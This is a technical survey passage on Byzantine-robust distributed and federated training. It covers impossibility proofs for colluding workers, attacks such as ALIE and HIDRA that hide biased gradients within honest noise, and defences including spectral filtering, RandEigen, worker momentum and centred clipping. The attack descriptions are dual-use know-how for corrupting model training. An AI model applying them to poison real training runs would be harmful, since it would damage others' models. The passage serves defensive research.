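The proof describes two situations, here called the noisy world and the attacked world. Let q be a small probability.

1. In the noisy world nobody colludes. The loss is μx²/2 − Gx, with its minimum at x = G/μ. A worker's gradient is μx − σ/√q with probability q and μx otherwise. Its mean is μx − σ√q, so G must equal σ√q, and its variance is σ²(1 − q), within the permitted σ².
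2. In the attacked world the loss is μx²/2, with its minimum at 0. Honest workers have no noise and always send μx. In each round the colluders draw a random number C with the same distribution as the number of large gradients in the noisy world. C of them send μx − σ/√q, and the rest send μx.
3. In both worlds the server receives C copies of one value and n − C copies of the other. The colluders can keep up the imitation unless C exceeds their number m, and the condition on δn makes it at least an even chance that this never happens in T rounds.
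4. A permutation-invariant method therefore produces the same model in both worlds. The two minima are σ√q/μ apart, so the model is wrong in at least one of them.

With 205 workers, 41 of them colluding, σ = 1, μ = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, the proof's q = δ/6 is 1/30. In the noisy world, about seven workers per round send a gradient 5.5 below the others, and the minimum is at 18.3. In the attacked world, the minimum is at 0. A server that averages the gradients settles around 18.3, which is the minimum in the noisy world but gives an excess loss of 1.67 in the attacked one. A server that takes the median ignores the rare large gradients and settles at 0, which gives the same excess loss in the noisy world. The best compromise is halfway between, at 9.1, where the excess loss is 0.42 in both worlds.

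The published proof ends with the value δσ²/(6μ), or 3.3 in this example, but this is μ times the squared distance between the two minima. The unavoidable loss is an eighth of that, δσ²/(48μ). If the imitation succeeds with a probability of only one half, the guaranteed loss halves to δσ²/(96μ). These corrections change only the constant factor. The choice of q is also very cautious for 205 workers. At q = 1/10, the chance that more than 41 workers draw the large gradient in any of 10,000 rounds is about 6%, and the unavoidable loss rises to about 1.2.

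Karimireddy and colleagues use the same construction to show that no rule can guarantee a squared error of lower order than δρ² in a single round, where ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between two honest gradients. The theorem about whole runs shows that the error need not average out, because the colluders can repeat the imitation in every round.

### How much the conditions matter

For 10,000 rounds, 4(1 + log T) is 40.8, so the theorem requires at least 41 colluders, or 205 workers if a fifth of them collude. Most experiments are far smaller, and with 25 workers and 5 colluders the condition fails by the second round. This limitation comes more from the inequality used in the proof than from the attack. With q still at δ/6, the exact binomial calculation gives a 57% chance that no round in 4,000 has more than five large gradients, so the floor applies to a system of this size too.

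The theorem concerns a worst-case problem, and honest noise that consists of rare, one-sided jumps is unusual. Gaussian noise doesn't remove the floor, however. Suppose the true gradient is μx − a in one world and μx + a in the other, the noise is Gaussian in both, and the server even knows σ. The two bell curves overlap. Wherever one curve is higher, colluders in the other world can supply the missing values. With many workers they have enough values to make the worlds look identical if

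2Φ(a/σ) − 1 ≤ δ/(1 − δ),

where the left side is the share of one curve that lies outside the other. For δ = 0.2, a can be as large as 0.32σ. This is exactly how far a fifth of the workers can push the median, so for one parameter with Gaussian noise no permutation-invariant method has a better worst case than the median. In the bowl with μ = 0.01 and σ = 1, the unavoidable loss is 5.1. It exceeds the 0.42 found above because the colluders now act in both worlds.

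A server can still lower the floor by using larger batches to reduce σ. In *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024) calculate that batches of order T, where T is the number of rounds, would make the bias small enough for convergence without any memory of earlier rounds. Each worker would then compute on the order of T² gradients, or about 100 million for 10,000 rounds. Their method avoids most of this computation by using very large batches only in rare, randomly chosen rounds.

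According to *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025), variance reduction can eliminate the effect of σ², but differences between the workers' data leave a separate error floor.

### Why the colluders must stay the same

A server that records which worker sent each gradient can distinguish the two worlds. After 100 rounds of the example, the workers have sent about 680 large gradients. In the noisy world these come from nearly all 205 workers, about three from each, while in the attacked world they all come from the same 41. Worker momentum, in which each worker sends a running average of its gradients, uses this difference.

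The difference exists only because the same workers collude in every round. If the 41 colluders could change from round to round, the large gradients in the attacked world could come from a new random group each time. The complete record, including the workers' names, would then look the same as in the noisy world, and no method could distinguish the two. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that no algorithm could converge in that case. They suggest registering all participants in advance, so that an attacker cannot return under new names.

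Dorfman and colleagues prove that their method converges nearly as fast when the colluding group changes occasionally as when it is fixed. This holds if the group changes in at most about √T of the T rounds, which is 100 in a run of 10,000. Beyond that, the guarantee worsens in proportion to the number of changes. They assume that every honest gradient is within a fixed distance of the true one, which excludes Gaussian noise. They study changing groups because phones join and leave federated training, and a machine can malfunction for a while and then recover.

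*Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) still cites the theorem as the formal proof that a more robust aggregation rule alone is not enough.

### What a large model changes

The theorem leaves much more room for improvement when a model has many parameters. All the noise in its example lies in one direction, whereas gradient noise may be spread over many. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every direction, the two-world argument above rules out only a bias vector shorter than 0.32σ. The median's bias is 0.32σ in every coordinate, so with d parameters its length is 0.32σ√d. For a million parameters, that is a thousand times the lower bound.

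*Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) traces this loss to rules that treat coordinates separately. Colluders can shift every coordinate a little, and inspecting coordinates one at a time will not reveal the shift.

A server can detect the shift by comparing gradients along directions other than the coordinate axes. Suppose a model has 10,000 parameters and ALIE shifts each gradient coordinate by one standard deviation, σ, which is too little to stand out in any single coordinate. Along the diagonal, the direction in which all coordinates increase equally, these shifts add up to 100σ. Honest gradients still vary by only about σ along the diagonal because their errors have mixed signs and mostly cancel.

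The server doesn't know the direction of the bias in advance, but the gradients have unusually large variance along it, which spectral filtering uses to look for it. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, developed versions of this method efficient enough to test on real data.

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the gradients.
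2. Find the direction in which their variance is largest.
3. If this variance is below a threshold, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, measure each gradient's distance from the mean along that direction, remove gradients with a probability proportional to this distance, and start again.

The method works because colluders cannot move the mean far without adding variance. If a fraction δ of the gradients lies at distance D from the honest mean, all on the same side, they shift the mean by δD and add δ(1 − δ)D² to the variance along that direction. A filter that accepts a variance of at most V therefore limits the shift to

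√(δV/(1 − δ)).

When V is a fixed multiple of σ², the bias is of order σ√δ and does not grow with d. The squared bias is of order δσ², the same as the theorem's floor. Filters can't go below that floor because they also ignore which worker sent each gradient. In the two-world example, a filter set for a variance of σ² would accept all the gradients and return their average, which is wrong in the attacked world.

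### Few workers and many parameters

The claim that the bias does not depend on d needs a qualification, because filters estimate variance from the gradients they receive. A system with 50 workers and a million parameters supplies only 50 gradients. Their total variance, dσ², can spread over at most 49 directions, so the variance along some direction is at least dσ²/49 even when all workers are honest. A filter can detect ALIE only if the attack stands out against this value, which is much larger than σ².

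When there are many more parameters than workers and the noise is equally large in all directions, the variance that ALIE adds is about nδ(1 − δ)z² times the honest maximum. With 51 workers, 10 of them colluding, this ratio is 8.0 at z = 1, the shift Baruch and colleagues used in their CIFAR-10 experiments. At z = 0.28, the value from the corrected ALIE formula, the ratio is 0.63, and the shift does not stand out from the honest variation.

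Practical filters must also leave a margin above the honest variance, or they discard honest gradients. Common thresholds range from √20 (about 4.5) to 9 times the honest maximum. The table uses the lower threshold for a system where a fifth of the workers collude.

| Workers | Largest z the filter accepts | Bias per coordinate with the filter | Bias with the median | Noise in a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
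| 50 | 0.75 | 0.15σ | 0.32σ | 0.14σ |
| 500 | 0.24 | 0.047σ | 0.32σ | 0.045σ |
| 5,000 | 0.075 | 0.015σ | 0.32σ | 0.014σ |

Adding workers reduces the filter's bias but not the median's. Even then, the filter's bias remains about as large as the noise in a plain average, and unlike that noise, it may not cancel out over the rounds. Real gradient noise is probably not spread evenly across directions. If most of it is in a few directions, the honest maximum is higher and the filter has to accept larger shifts.

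### HIDRA and the cost of filtering

The gradient covariance matrix of a model with a million parameters has a trillion entries. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* therefore splits the gradients into chunks of 1,000 coordinates and filters each chunk separately. These practical filters stopped the earlier attacks they were tested against, including IPM.

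Choudhary and colleagues designed an attack called HIDRA against this shortcut of filtering the gradient in chunks. In every chunk, the colluders push the mean towards zero by about as much as the variance threshold allows. Each chunk passes the filter, but the biases add up over the whole vector. A model with 1.7 million parameters has 1,700 chunks, so the total bias is about 41 (√1,700) times the bias in one chunk. Splitting the gradient therefore makes the bias grow with √d again, which filtering was supposed to prevent.

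The HIDRA experiments used 100 workers, 20 of them colluding, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (a set of small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell from 94% to 7% on MNIST, by 70 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST and by 62 on CIFAR-10, while earlier attacks lowered it by less than 5 points in the same setting. When the colluders saw only their own gradients, accuracy fell by 86, 65 and 26 points.

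Choudhary and colleagues argue that the computational obstacle is fundamental. They show that, for certain inputs, any rule whose bias doesn't depend on d could also be used to find the direction of largest variance with little extra work, and the best general methods they know for finding that direction take time proportional to d³. But their own experiments used 100 workers, few enough for a server to avoid the obstacle by computing the inner products between all pairs of gradients. The resulting 100 × 100 matrix has the same non-zero variances as the d × d covariance matrix and gives each gradient's position along the direction of largest variance. This takes time proportional to n²d, as Krum does, and doesn't require splitting the gradients into chunks. HIDRA therefore exposes a weakness in how people had implemented filters, but doesn't invalidate the filters' theoretical guarantee.

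### A filter that runs in nearly linear time

*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for chunks in a different way. Its filter, RandEigen, first projects every gradient at random onto far fewer dimensions, a number proportional to log d, which approximately preserves distances. The server then finds the direction of largest variance in the smaller space, decides which workers to exclude, and averages the full-length gradients of the others. RandEigen needs no threshold, because it stops when the largest variance changes little from one pass to the next. Its running time is nearly proportional to nd, the size of the input.

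Before RandEigen, Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge (2018), in *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time*, gave an algorithm that combines this speed with a bias bound independent of d. The survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) describes another. Lee and colleagues' claim that RandEigen is the first such rule is therefore too strong as a matter of theory. However, Choudhary and colleagues doubted that either earlier algorithm was practical for large models, partly because the 2018 algorithm relies on an optimisation solver for which they knew no efficient version. RandEigen's contribution is a simple, practical method.

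The tests used image classifiers with about 260,000 parameters and BERT, a language model with about 130 million parameters, which classified sentences by sentiment. A fifth of the workers colluded.

| Task | RandEigen, no attack | RandEigen under HIDRA | Chunked filter under HIDRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.5% | 93.4% | 9.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 81.1% | 76.8% | 10.1% |
| Sentiment (BERT) | 92.5% | 92.7% | 43.7% |

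RandEigen took about 2 seconds per round to aggregate gradients, compared with 37 to 40 seconds for the chunked filter. Without an attack, it reduced accuracy by at most 2 points relative to plain averaging. It also withstood nine other attacks, most of which produce gradients far larger than honest ones.

RandEigen's proven guarantee is much weaker than these results. It applies only when fewer than one worker in twelve colludes, and it limits the bias to √20(2/δ + 2) times the largest honest standard deviation in any direction. With 4 colluders among 50 workers, this factor is about 121. The largest honest standard deviation is at least a seventh of the total noise in this case, so the bound allows a bias of at least 17 times the total noise, while the median's proven limit is 2.2 times. RandEigen's guarantee is better than the median's only with about 3,000 workers or more. The factor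 also grows as colluders become rarer, which is surely a weakness of the proof and not of the method.

RandEigen's success against HIDRA is also limited evidence, because HIDRA targets a fixed threshold and separate chunks, and RandEigen has neither. Lee and colleagues did not design a new attack around their own stopping rule. They warn that an attack might achieve its goal without biasing any single step much, and they leave such attacks to future work. ALIE is an attack of this kind and was already six years old, but it is not among the ten they tested.

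## What do momentum and other forms of memory across rounds achieve?

With worker momentum, every worker sends an average of its recent gradients. Averaging reduces the noise in what honest workers send, so colluding workers have less noise in which to hide a bias. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* proved that worker momentum can remove the error floor when all honest workers draw from the same data.

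### Averaging before aggregating

Each honest worker i keeps a vector mᵢ, and one round of training becomes:

1. The worker computes a gradient gᵢ on a fresh batch, as before.
2. It updates its running average, mᵢ ← (1 − β)gᵢ + βmᵢ, where β is a number between 0 and 1.
3. It sends mᵢ to the server instead of gᵢ.
4. The server applies the median, Krum or another rule to the n vectors and updates the model with the result.

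A gradient that is k rounds old has weight (1 − β)βᵏ in the average. Honest errors from different rounds are independent, so their variances add up with squared weights:

(1 − β)²σ²(1 + β² + β⁴ + …) = σ²(1 − β)/(1 + β),

with σ per coordinate. The standard deviation of the noise is therefore multiplied by √((1 − β)/(1 + β)), which is about 0.23 at β = 0.9 and 0.07 at β = 0.99. A shift that is the same in every round keeps its full size, because the weights themselves add up to one.

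If colluders keep sending the ALIE vector with a shift of one standard deviation of the raw gradients, that shift is 4.4 standard deviations of what honest workers now send at β = 0.9, and 14 at β = 0.99. Well-informed colluders would measure the smaller spread and reduce their shift to match. They would then be as hard to detect as before but do less damage.

The table shows the effect on the median when there are many workers, a fifth of them collude, and the noise is Gaussian. The last column gives the excess loss for a quadratic loss function with curvature 0.01 when σ = 1.

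| β | Noise left | Same noise as a batch this many times larger | Median's bias | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 0.32σ | 5.1 |
| 0.9 | 23% | 19 | 0.073σ | 0.27 |
| 0.99 | 7% | 199 | 0.023σ | 0.026 |
| 0.999 | 2% | 1,999 | 0.007σ | 0.003 |

Momentum helps Krum in the same way. With 10 colluders among 50 workers, Krum's guarantee about direction requires a gradient 19.6 times as long as the total noise in what each worker sends. If the model moves slowly enough for old gradients to remain accurate, momentum lowers this requirement to 4.5 times the noise of a raw gradient at β = 0.9, and to 1.4 times at β = 0.99. With 11 colluders among 25 workers and ε = 0.1, the idealised inner-product manipulation attack on Krum works when the gradient is shorter than 3.0 times the total noise, and momentum at β = 0.9 lowers this limit to 0.7 times the raw noise.

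Momentum also exposes the colluders in the two-world example with 205 workers, where 41 colluders imitate rare large gradients. At β = 0.99, the workers' averages in the noisy world, where nobody colludes, all lie about 0.18 below the common value, give or take 0.07. If the colluders average their imitations in the attacked world, their vectors lie about 0.91 below the common value, far from the honest workers' vectors.

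### The cost of old gradients

The gradients in a running average come from earlier versions of the model. Their mean age is β/(1 − β) rounds, which is 9 rounds at β = 0.9 and 99 at β = 0.99. Each round moves the model by the step size η times the length of the update, and this changes the gradient by at most L times that distance. The average can therefore be wrong by about Lηβ/(1 − β) times the length of an update. With L = 0.01 and η = 0.1, this error can be about 1% of the update's length at β = 0.9, 10% at β = 0.99 and 100% at β = 0.999.

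Too much momentum makes the model overshoot. On a quadratic loss with curvature μ, the model oscillates around the minimum when 1 − β is less than about 4ημ, so a server that sets β close to one also needs a smaller step size. The convergence proof of Karimireddy and colleagues links the two by setting 1 − β = 8Lη.

The averages also take time to form. In the theorem, each worker's average starts as a single gradient, with its full noise. At β = 0.99, an honest worker's noise is still 37% of its original size after 100 rounds and 9% after 300, so colluders have more freedom early in the run. The delay is longer for workers that take part only occasionally, such as mobile phones. If a worker joins one round in ten, the mean age of the gradients in its average at β = 0.9 is about 90 rounds instead of 9.

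### Why momentum at the server is not enough

Many ordinary training programs apply momentum at the server, which combines the gradients of each round and then averages the results over time. If the server combines gradients with a plain average, averaging each worker's gradients over time first would give the same vector. The median and Krum are not linear, so the order matters for them.

When 10 of 50 workers collude and none use momentum, the median has a bias of 0.32σ per coordinate and noise of about 0.20σ. Server momentum with β = 0.9 reduces the noise to 0.05σ but leaves the bias at 0.32σ, because the colluders have already exploited the full spread of the raw gradients. Worker momentum also reduces the noise to about 0.05σ, but it reduces the bias too, to 0.07σ.

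If the server kept a separate running average for each worker, the impossibility theorem would not apply, and the server would get the same protection as from worker momentum. For 50 workers and a million parameters, it would have to store 50 million numbers.

### Centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues combined worker momentum with centred clipping. The server starts from a centre v, normally the previous round's aggregate, and computes

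v ← v + (1/n) Σ (mᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − v‖).

If a vector is farther than τ from the centre, the server shortens its difference from the centre to length τ. It leaves all other vectors unchanged. One worker can therefore move the result by at most τ/n, and all the colluders together can move it by at most δτ. The computation takes time proportional to n.

Suppose the centre is 0.9, τ is 0.5, five honest workers send 0.5, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and two colluders send −10. The honest workers' differences from the centre add up to 0.5. The server cuts each colluder's difference from −10.9 to −0.5, so all seven differences add up to −0.5. Adding their average to the old centre gives a new centre of 0.83. The plain average of the seven values would have been −2.14.

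A small radius τ distorts honest vectors, and a large one gives colluders more influence. The proof uses a radius of order ρ/√δ, where ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between two honest vectors. The colluders can then move the result by about √δ · ρ. The squared error is of order δρ², the lowest order that any rule can guarantee. However, the server has to know roughly how large ρ is, and ρ changes with β.

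After l repetitions of the formula in one round, the proven bound is

E‖v − m̄‖² ≤ 3(9.7δ)ˡ · E‖v₀ − m̄‖² + 4000δρ²,

where m̄ is the honest average and v₀ the starting centre. The bound holds only if at most a tenth of the workers collude. At exactly a tenth, each repetition reduces the contribution of a bad starting point by just 3%. If the starting centre is already within about ρ of the honest average, one repetition is enough.

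The factor of 4,000 makes the guarantee very loose. Allouah and colleagues' bound for the median is at least about 2ρ², so centred clipping has the better guarantee only when fewer than about one worker in 2,000 colludes. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the constants.

Centred clipping has a clearer advantage when honest gradients are far from Gaussian. In one experiment without colluders, 16 workers trained on MNIST with one image per batch. Each digit class was half as common as the one before it, so the two most common classes made up 75% of the data. Models trained with the median or the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors) never exceeded 75% accuracy. They learned only the two most common classes, because both rules treated gradients from rare digits as outliers. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean did not have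 this limit.

### A convergence rate without a floor

With worker momentum and a rule whose squared error is at most cδρ², Karimireddy and colleagues prove that

average of E‖∇f(wₜ)‖² over T rounds ≲ √(σ²(1/n + δ)/T),

where σ² is the total noise variance of one worker's gradient. The symbol ≲ hides constants that depend on c, the smoothness of the loss and the initial loss. The right-hand side goes to zero as T grows, whereas the corresponding bound for a rule without memory contains a bias term b² that never shrinks.

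The floor disappears only because β changes with the number of rounds, T. For a fixed β, the proof still contains the term 10cδ(1 − β)σ², which is a lower floor. The theorem removes this term by shrinking both the step size and 1 − β in proportion to 1/√T. If L, the total noise variance and the initial excess loss are all 1, and the server uses the trimmed mean with 10 colluders among 50 workers, the theorem's formula gives β = 0.982 for 10,000 rounds and β = 0.998 for a million. Someone who uses β = 0.9 for every run should therefore expect a much smaller bias, but not convergence to zero gradient.

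Even without a floor, colluders make training slower. With 50 workers, 1/n + δ rises from 0.02 with no colluders to 0.22 with ten, so reaching the same bound takes eleven times as many rounds. Adding workers barely helps if the colluding fraction stays the same, since the sum cannot fall below 0.20. Including the constant c makes the slowdown look much worse, because with the coefficients of Allouah and colleagues, the factor multiplying 1/T under the square root grows about 68-fold for the trimmed mean and 179-fold for the median.

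Under the theorem's formula, steps should also be smaller and averaging heavier when there are more colluders. A remark after the theorem gives the same advice, but the order of magnitude printed there for the step size and 1 − β grows with δ, which must be a mistake.

The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth, honest gradients are unbiased with bounded variance, all honest workers sample data from the same distribution, and the same workers collude throughout. It does not require a convex loss.

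### The CIFAR-10 tests of 2021

Karimireddy and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers for 100 epochs. Each worker used batches of 32 images, which are small enough to leave considerable noise. They tested five aggregation rules with β = 0, 0.9 and 0.99: Krum, the median, the geometric median, the trimmed mean and centred clipping. The attacks were ALIE, inner-product manipulation with ε = 0.1, and two simpler ones, one that reverses gradients and one that falsifies labels.

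Momentum generally helped every rule, most of all against ALIE and inner-product manipulation. Larger values of β made training more stable. Centred clipping did best in almost every test and, with momentum, came very close to the accuracy of training without attackers.

These results agree with the theory, but the proof for centred clipping does not cover them, because both 11 colluders among 25 workers (44%) and 5 (20%) exceed the fraction it allows. It is also unclear how many colluders the ALIE runs used, since the main text gives 5 for ALIE and 11 for inner-product manipulation, but the appendix gives 11 for every attack. The corrected ALIE formula gives the reported shift of z ≈ 1.06 for 11 colluders, but only 0.25 for 5. Some experiments had only two repetitions.

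The set-up makes it harder to tell what caused the improvement. The clipping radius τ was 100, and centred clipping is the same as plain averaging when no vector lies farther than τ from the centre. Part of its success may therefore be due to the weakness of these attacks against averaging. Inner-product manipulation with ε = 0.1, for example, slows averaging but does not reverse it.

Karimireddy and colleagues also point out that standard software computes m ← g + βm, without the factor 1 − β. This multiplies the effective learning rate by 1/(1 − β), which is 10 at β = 0.9 and 100 at β = 0.99. If the tests used the standard form with the same learning rate throughout, the runs with more momentum also took longer steps.

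El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, who had earlier proposed Bulyan, independently published experiments on distributed momentum in 2021. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, the work provided evidence that momentum can help but no theoretical guarantee.

### Adding up each worker's gradients

SafeguardSGD (Allen-Zhu, Ebrahimian, Li and Alistarh, 2021) uses memory to identify and exclude colluding workers. The server adds up each worker's gradients over a window of rounds and compares the totals. A steady bias eventually stands out because its sum grows in proportion to the number of rounds T, while the summed errors of honest workers grow only in proportion to √T.

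For example, suppose the server excludes a worker when its total differs from the others by more than three times the typical error in an honest worker's total. An ALIE shift of z = 1 is as long as one worker's noise in a single round, so it crosses that threshold after about 9 rounds. A shift of z = 0.28 takes about 115 rounds. A colluder can avoid exclusion by keeping its accumulated shift below the threshold, but this limits its average shift per round to about 3/√T times the noise over a window of T rounds, so a longer window reduces the harm it can do unnoticed.

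Karimireddy and colleagues raise several objections to SafeguardSGD. Its guarantee assumes that no honest gradient ever differs from the true one by more than a fixed amount. This rules out even Gaussian noise, whereas the theorem for worker momentum needs only bounded variance. Permanently excluding workers is risky because the server may exclude an honest one by mistake. Clearing the list of suspects after each window avoids this risk but makes the result depend on the window's length. The experiments also used different window lengths for different attacks, but a real attacker could choose its attack after the defender had set the window lengths.

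SafeguardSGD uses past gradients to decide whose gradient to accept in the current round. A worker that has behaved well can therefore send one enormous vector, which the server applies before excluding the worker. An experiment on CIFAR-10 demonstrated this weakness with ten workers, four of them colluding. The colluders sent random numbers with a standard deviation of 100 million, either in round 1 or in round 2,000. The model trained with SafeguardSGD did not recover, but centred clipping resisted the attack even without momentum.

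This shows a gap in the published algorithm, though one that seems easy to close. If honest errors have a known maximum size, as the guarantee assumes, the server can reject any vector that is far too long before adding it. SafeguardSGD's guarantee is stronger than the one for worker momentum in one respect, because it also rules out saddle points, which are flat places where the loss still falls in some direction.

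### Correcting old gradients and enlarging batches

Variance reduction is a family of methods that reduce gradient noise by reusing earlier computations. Karimireddy and colleagues adapted one that corrects the stale gradients in worker momentum. In each round, a worker uses the same batch to compute a gradient at the current model, g(wₜ), and another at the previous model, g(wₜ₋₁). It then sends

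mₜ = (1 − β)g(wₜ) + β[mₜ₋₁ + g(wₜ) − g(wₜ₋₁)].

The difference g(wₜ) − g(wₜ₋₁) corrects the old average for the model's latest step. If the loss is bowl-shaped and the noise does not depend on the parameters, the correction is exact, and the average contains only the current gradient and averaged noise. In general, the correction removes the systematic error due to age but leaves random error.

The average squared gradient norm then falls in proportion to T^(−2/3) instead of T^(−1/2). Running a hundred times as long lowers the bound by a factor of about 22, compared with 10 for ordinary momentum, but each worker must compute two gradients per round. The theorem also requires the gradient on each random batch to change smoothly with the parameters, while ordinary momentum requires this only of the overall loss. The proof assumes a first batch about as large as the number of rounds, though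 Karimireddy and colleagues say that changing step sizes would avoid this. They tested only ordinary momentum in their experiments.

Larger batches reduce noise without using old gradients. A batch 19 times as large reduces noise as much as momentum with β = 0.9, but requires 19 times as much computation per round. Momentum achieves this reduction with almost no extra computation, as long as the model moves slowly. The two methods can be combined, but momentum helps less as batches grow because there is less noise left to remove.

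Ruan and colleagues tested this on MNIST with 17 workers, no colluders and a network with one hidden layer of 200 units. With one image per batch and similar data on every worker, training with robust rules but no momentum did much worse than plain averaging with momentum. Worker momentum with β = 0.9 almost closed the gap. With 64 images per batch and very different data on each worker, momentum made a negligible difference, and both versions remained worse than plain averaging.

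Momentum helps even without an attack, because differences among honest workers' gradients can bias a robust aggregation rule. Averaging each worker's gradients over many rounds reduces these differences and makes the noise more nearly Gaussian, so skewed data bias the median less.

### How low is the floor with and without momentum?

The theory of Ruan and colleagues covers every rule with a finite robustness coefficient κ. For identically distributed data, it gives these limits on the average squared gradient norm after a long run, with σ² the total noise variance:

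- without momentum, a floor of order κσ²;
- with worker momentum, no floor, provided that the step size and 1 − β go to zero together.

If the loss also satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition with constant μ, momentum removes a floor of order κσ²/μ on the final model's excess loss. When honest workers hold different data, an additional floor remains regardless of how much momentum is used.

Momentum does not improve the rate at which the rest of the error falls, which remains 1/√T in general and 1/T under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. The proven constants for momentum are also large. For identical data and a long run, they give a bound of about 2016κLησ² plus a smaller term that shrinks with the number of honest workers. Since the proof sets β = 1 − 36Lη, this bound is lower than the floor κσ² only when β is above about 0.982. The experiments used β of at most 0.9, where the simple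 calculation of the noise shows that momentum already helps.

Ruan and colleagues also proved that, without momentum, the order of the floor cannot be lowered for the whole class of rules. A simple case of their construction has two workers, both honest, and a bowl-shaped loss with one parameter.

1. Each worker's gradient is too high or too low by σ, with equal probability.
2. In half of the rounds both errors have the same sign, so the two gradients agree and the rule must return their average.
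3. In the other half the gradients differ. A coefficient of κ permits an error of up to √κ · σ, and the rule in the construction always makes that error in the same direction.
4. The average bias is therefore √κ · σ/2, and the model settles where the squared gradient is κσ²/4.

This matches the upper limit apart from a constant. With worker momentum, the difference between the two workers' averages shrinks as β approaches one, and the permitted error shrinks with it.

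The proof uses a rule designed to fail, without any colluders. It shows that knowing κ alone cannot guarantee a lower floor, but not that the median or Krum reaches that floor under attack. For the median with 10 colluders among 50 workers, κ is 7.1, but with Gaussian noise the colluders can cause a squared bias of only about 0.1 times the total noise variance, so the theoretical floor is about 70 times too high. The impossibility theorem gives a lower floor, of order δσ² for the squared gradient.

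Ruan and colleagues found that momentum reduced the error in every scenario they tested with 4 colluders among 17 workers. They trained on MNIST with one image per batch and on CIFAR-10 with four images per batch. The aggregation rules were Krum or Multi-Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median, and the attacks included ALIE. Accuracy stayed below that of an ideal server that averages only honest workers, as expected because the workers' data differed.

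Their version of ALIE differed slightly from the original. In every round, the colluders chose the shift, positive or negative, that moved that round's aggregate farthest from the honest mean. With symmetric noise, the best sign can change between rounds, and the shifts then partly cancel. The attack may therefore have been stronger in single rounds but weaker over the whole run than one that always pushes in the same direction.

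### Momentum in a newer optimiser

Most of this work uses plain gradient steps. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) extends worker momentum to Muon, a recent optimiser that has done well in training language models. Muon treats each layer's weights as a matrix and replaces the layer's momentum with a matrix that has the same principal directions, all with equal strength. In the robust version, workers send their running averages, and the server combines them with a robust rule before equalising the directions.

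The noise term in the convergence bound has the same factor √((1 − β)/(1 + β)) as before. For identically distributed data, the bound on the gradient norm goes to zero if β approaches one at the right rate. The method also adds a factor that depends on the model's size. For a single matrix, this factor can be as large as the square root of the smaller dimension, or about 23 for a 512 × 512 matrix. The proof assumes either exact equalisation or an approximation with limited error. Malinovsky and colleagues did not check whether the fast approximation in their experiments meets that limit.

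Their main tests trained ResNet-18, a larger image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 500 rounds with 25 workers, five of them colluding. The workers held very different data. The server averaged vectors in random pairs and took an approximate geometric median of the results. With β = 0.9, Muon reached 88.0% accuracy without an attack and 74.0% under the most damaging one, in which colluders shift each coordinate of the honest average by 0.45 honest standard deviations, towards zero or past it. The next best method, which uses only the signs of the aggregate, fell from 54.3% to 41.3% under the same attack. Muon lost 14 points and the sign-based method lost 13, so Muon's advantage comes mainly from learning faster within 500 rounds. The ALIE attack used a shift of only 0.1 standard deviations, so its results are weak evidence about stronger versions.

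Varying β gave a result that the theory of long runs does not predict.

| β | Noise left | Mean age of gradients, rounds | Muon's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 73.4% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 2.3 | 82.7% |
| 0.9 | 23% | 9 | 74.0% |
| 0.97 | 12% | 32 | 51.0% |

Momentum helped considerably at some settings, but β = 0.9 did hardly better than no momentum, and β = 0.97 did far worse. The colluding workers scaled their shift to the spread of the honest workers' gradients, so heavier averaging should have weakened the attack. Most likely, old gradients slowed learning too much in such a short run. Each worker also used 128 images per batch, which left less noise for momentum to remove, and momentum cannot reduce disagreement caused by differences in the workers' data. The best β therefore depends on the length of the run and the source of the disagreement, and a value chosen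 only to minimise noise can be harmful.

Momentum does not remove the need for a robust aggregation rule. Under the milder attacks, averaging the paired vectors did at least as well as the geometric median in all twelve comparisons. In one such attack, five colluders among 25 send the honest average multiplied by −0.1, which shrinks the plain average to 0.78 times the honest one. Muon ignores the length of its input, so this shrinkage does not affect its update. A stronger attacker tried four malicious vectors against the geometric median in every round and sent the most effective one. Accuracy fell from 88.7% to 10.0% (chance level) with averaging and from 88.1% to 36.5% with the geometric median, even though the attacker had chosen its vectors against the geometric median.

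Malinovsky and colleagues tested whether Muon itself resists attacks better by continuing training from the same Muon-trained models with either Muon or an update that rescaled each layer's momentum without equalising its directions. Without an attack, Muon reached 91.4% and the other update 90.8%. When the colluders sent the honest average multiplied by −5, Muon lost 1.9 points less (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 3.3). Under a strong version of the attack on individual coordinates, the difference was 0.8 points, and the interval included zero.

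They also trained a language model with 38 million parameters on short children's stories, using seven honest workers and two colluders. They measured perplexity per byte, where lower is better and 1 is perfect prediction. Muon scored 1.875 without an attack and 1.938 under the strong coordinate attack, compared with 2.268 and 2.358 for AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models. The AdamW workers sent their current gradients without averaging them with earlier ones, so the comparison does not separate the effect of worker momentum from that of the optimiser.

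## How have later attacks chosen their direction and answered the new defences?

An attacker who hides within the variation among honest workers' gradients must choose which way to push the model and how far. ALIE shifts every parameter the same way by a fixed number of standard deviations, and inner-product manipulation pushes against the current gradient. Later attacks choose the direction or size more deliberately, and several target defences that use memory.

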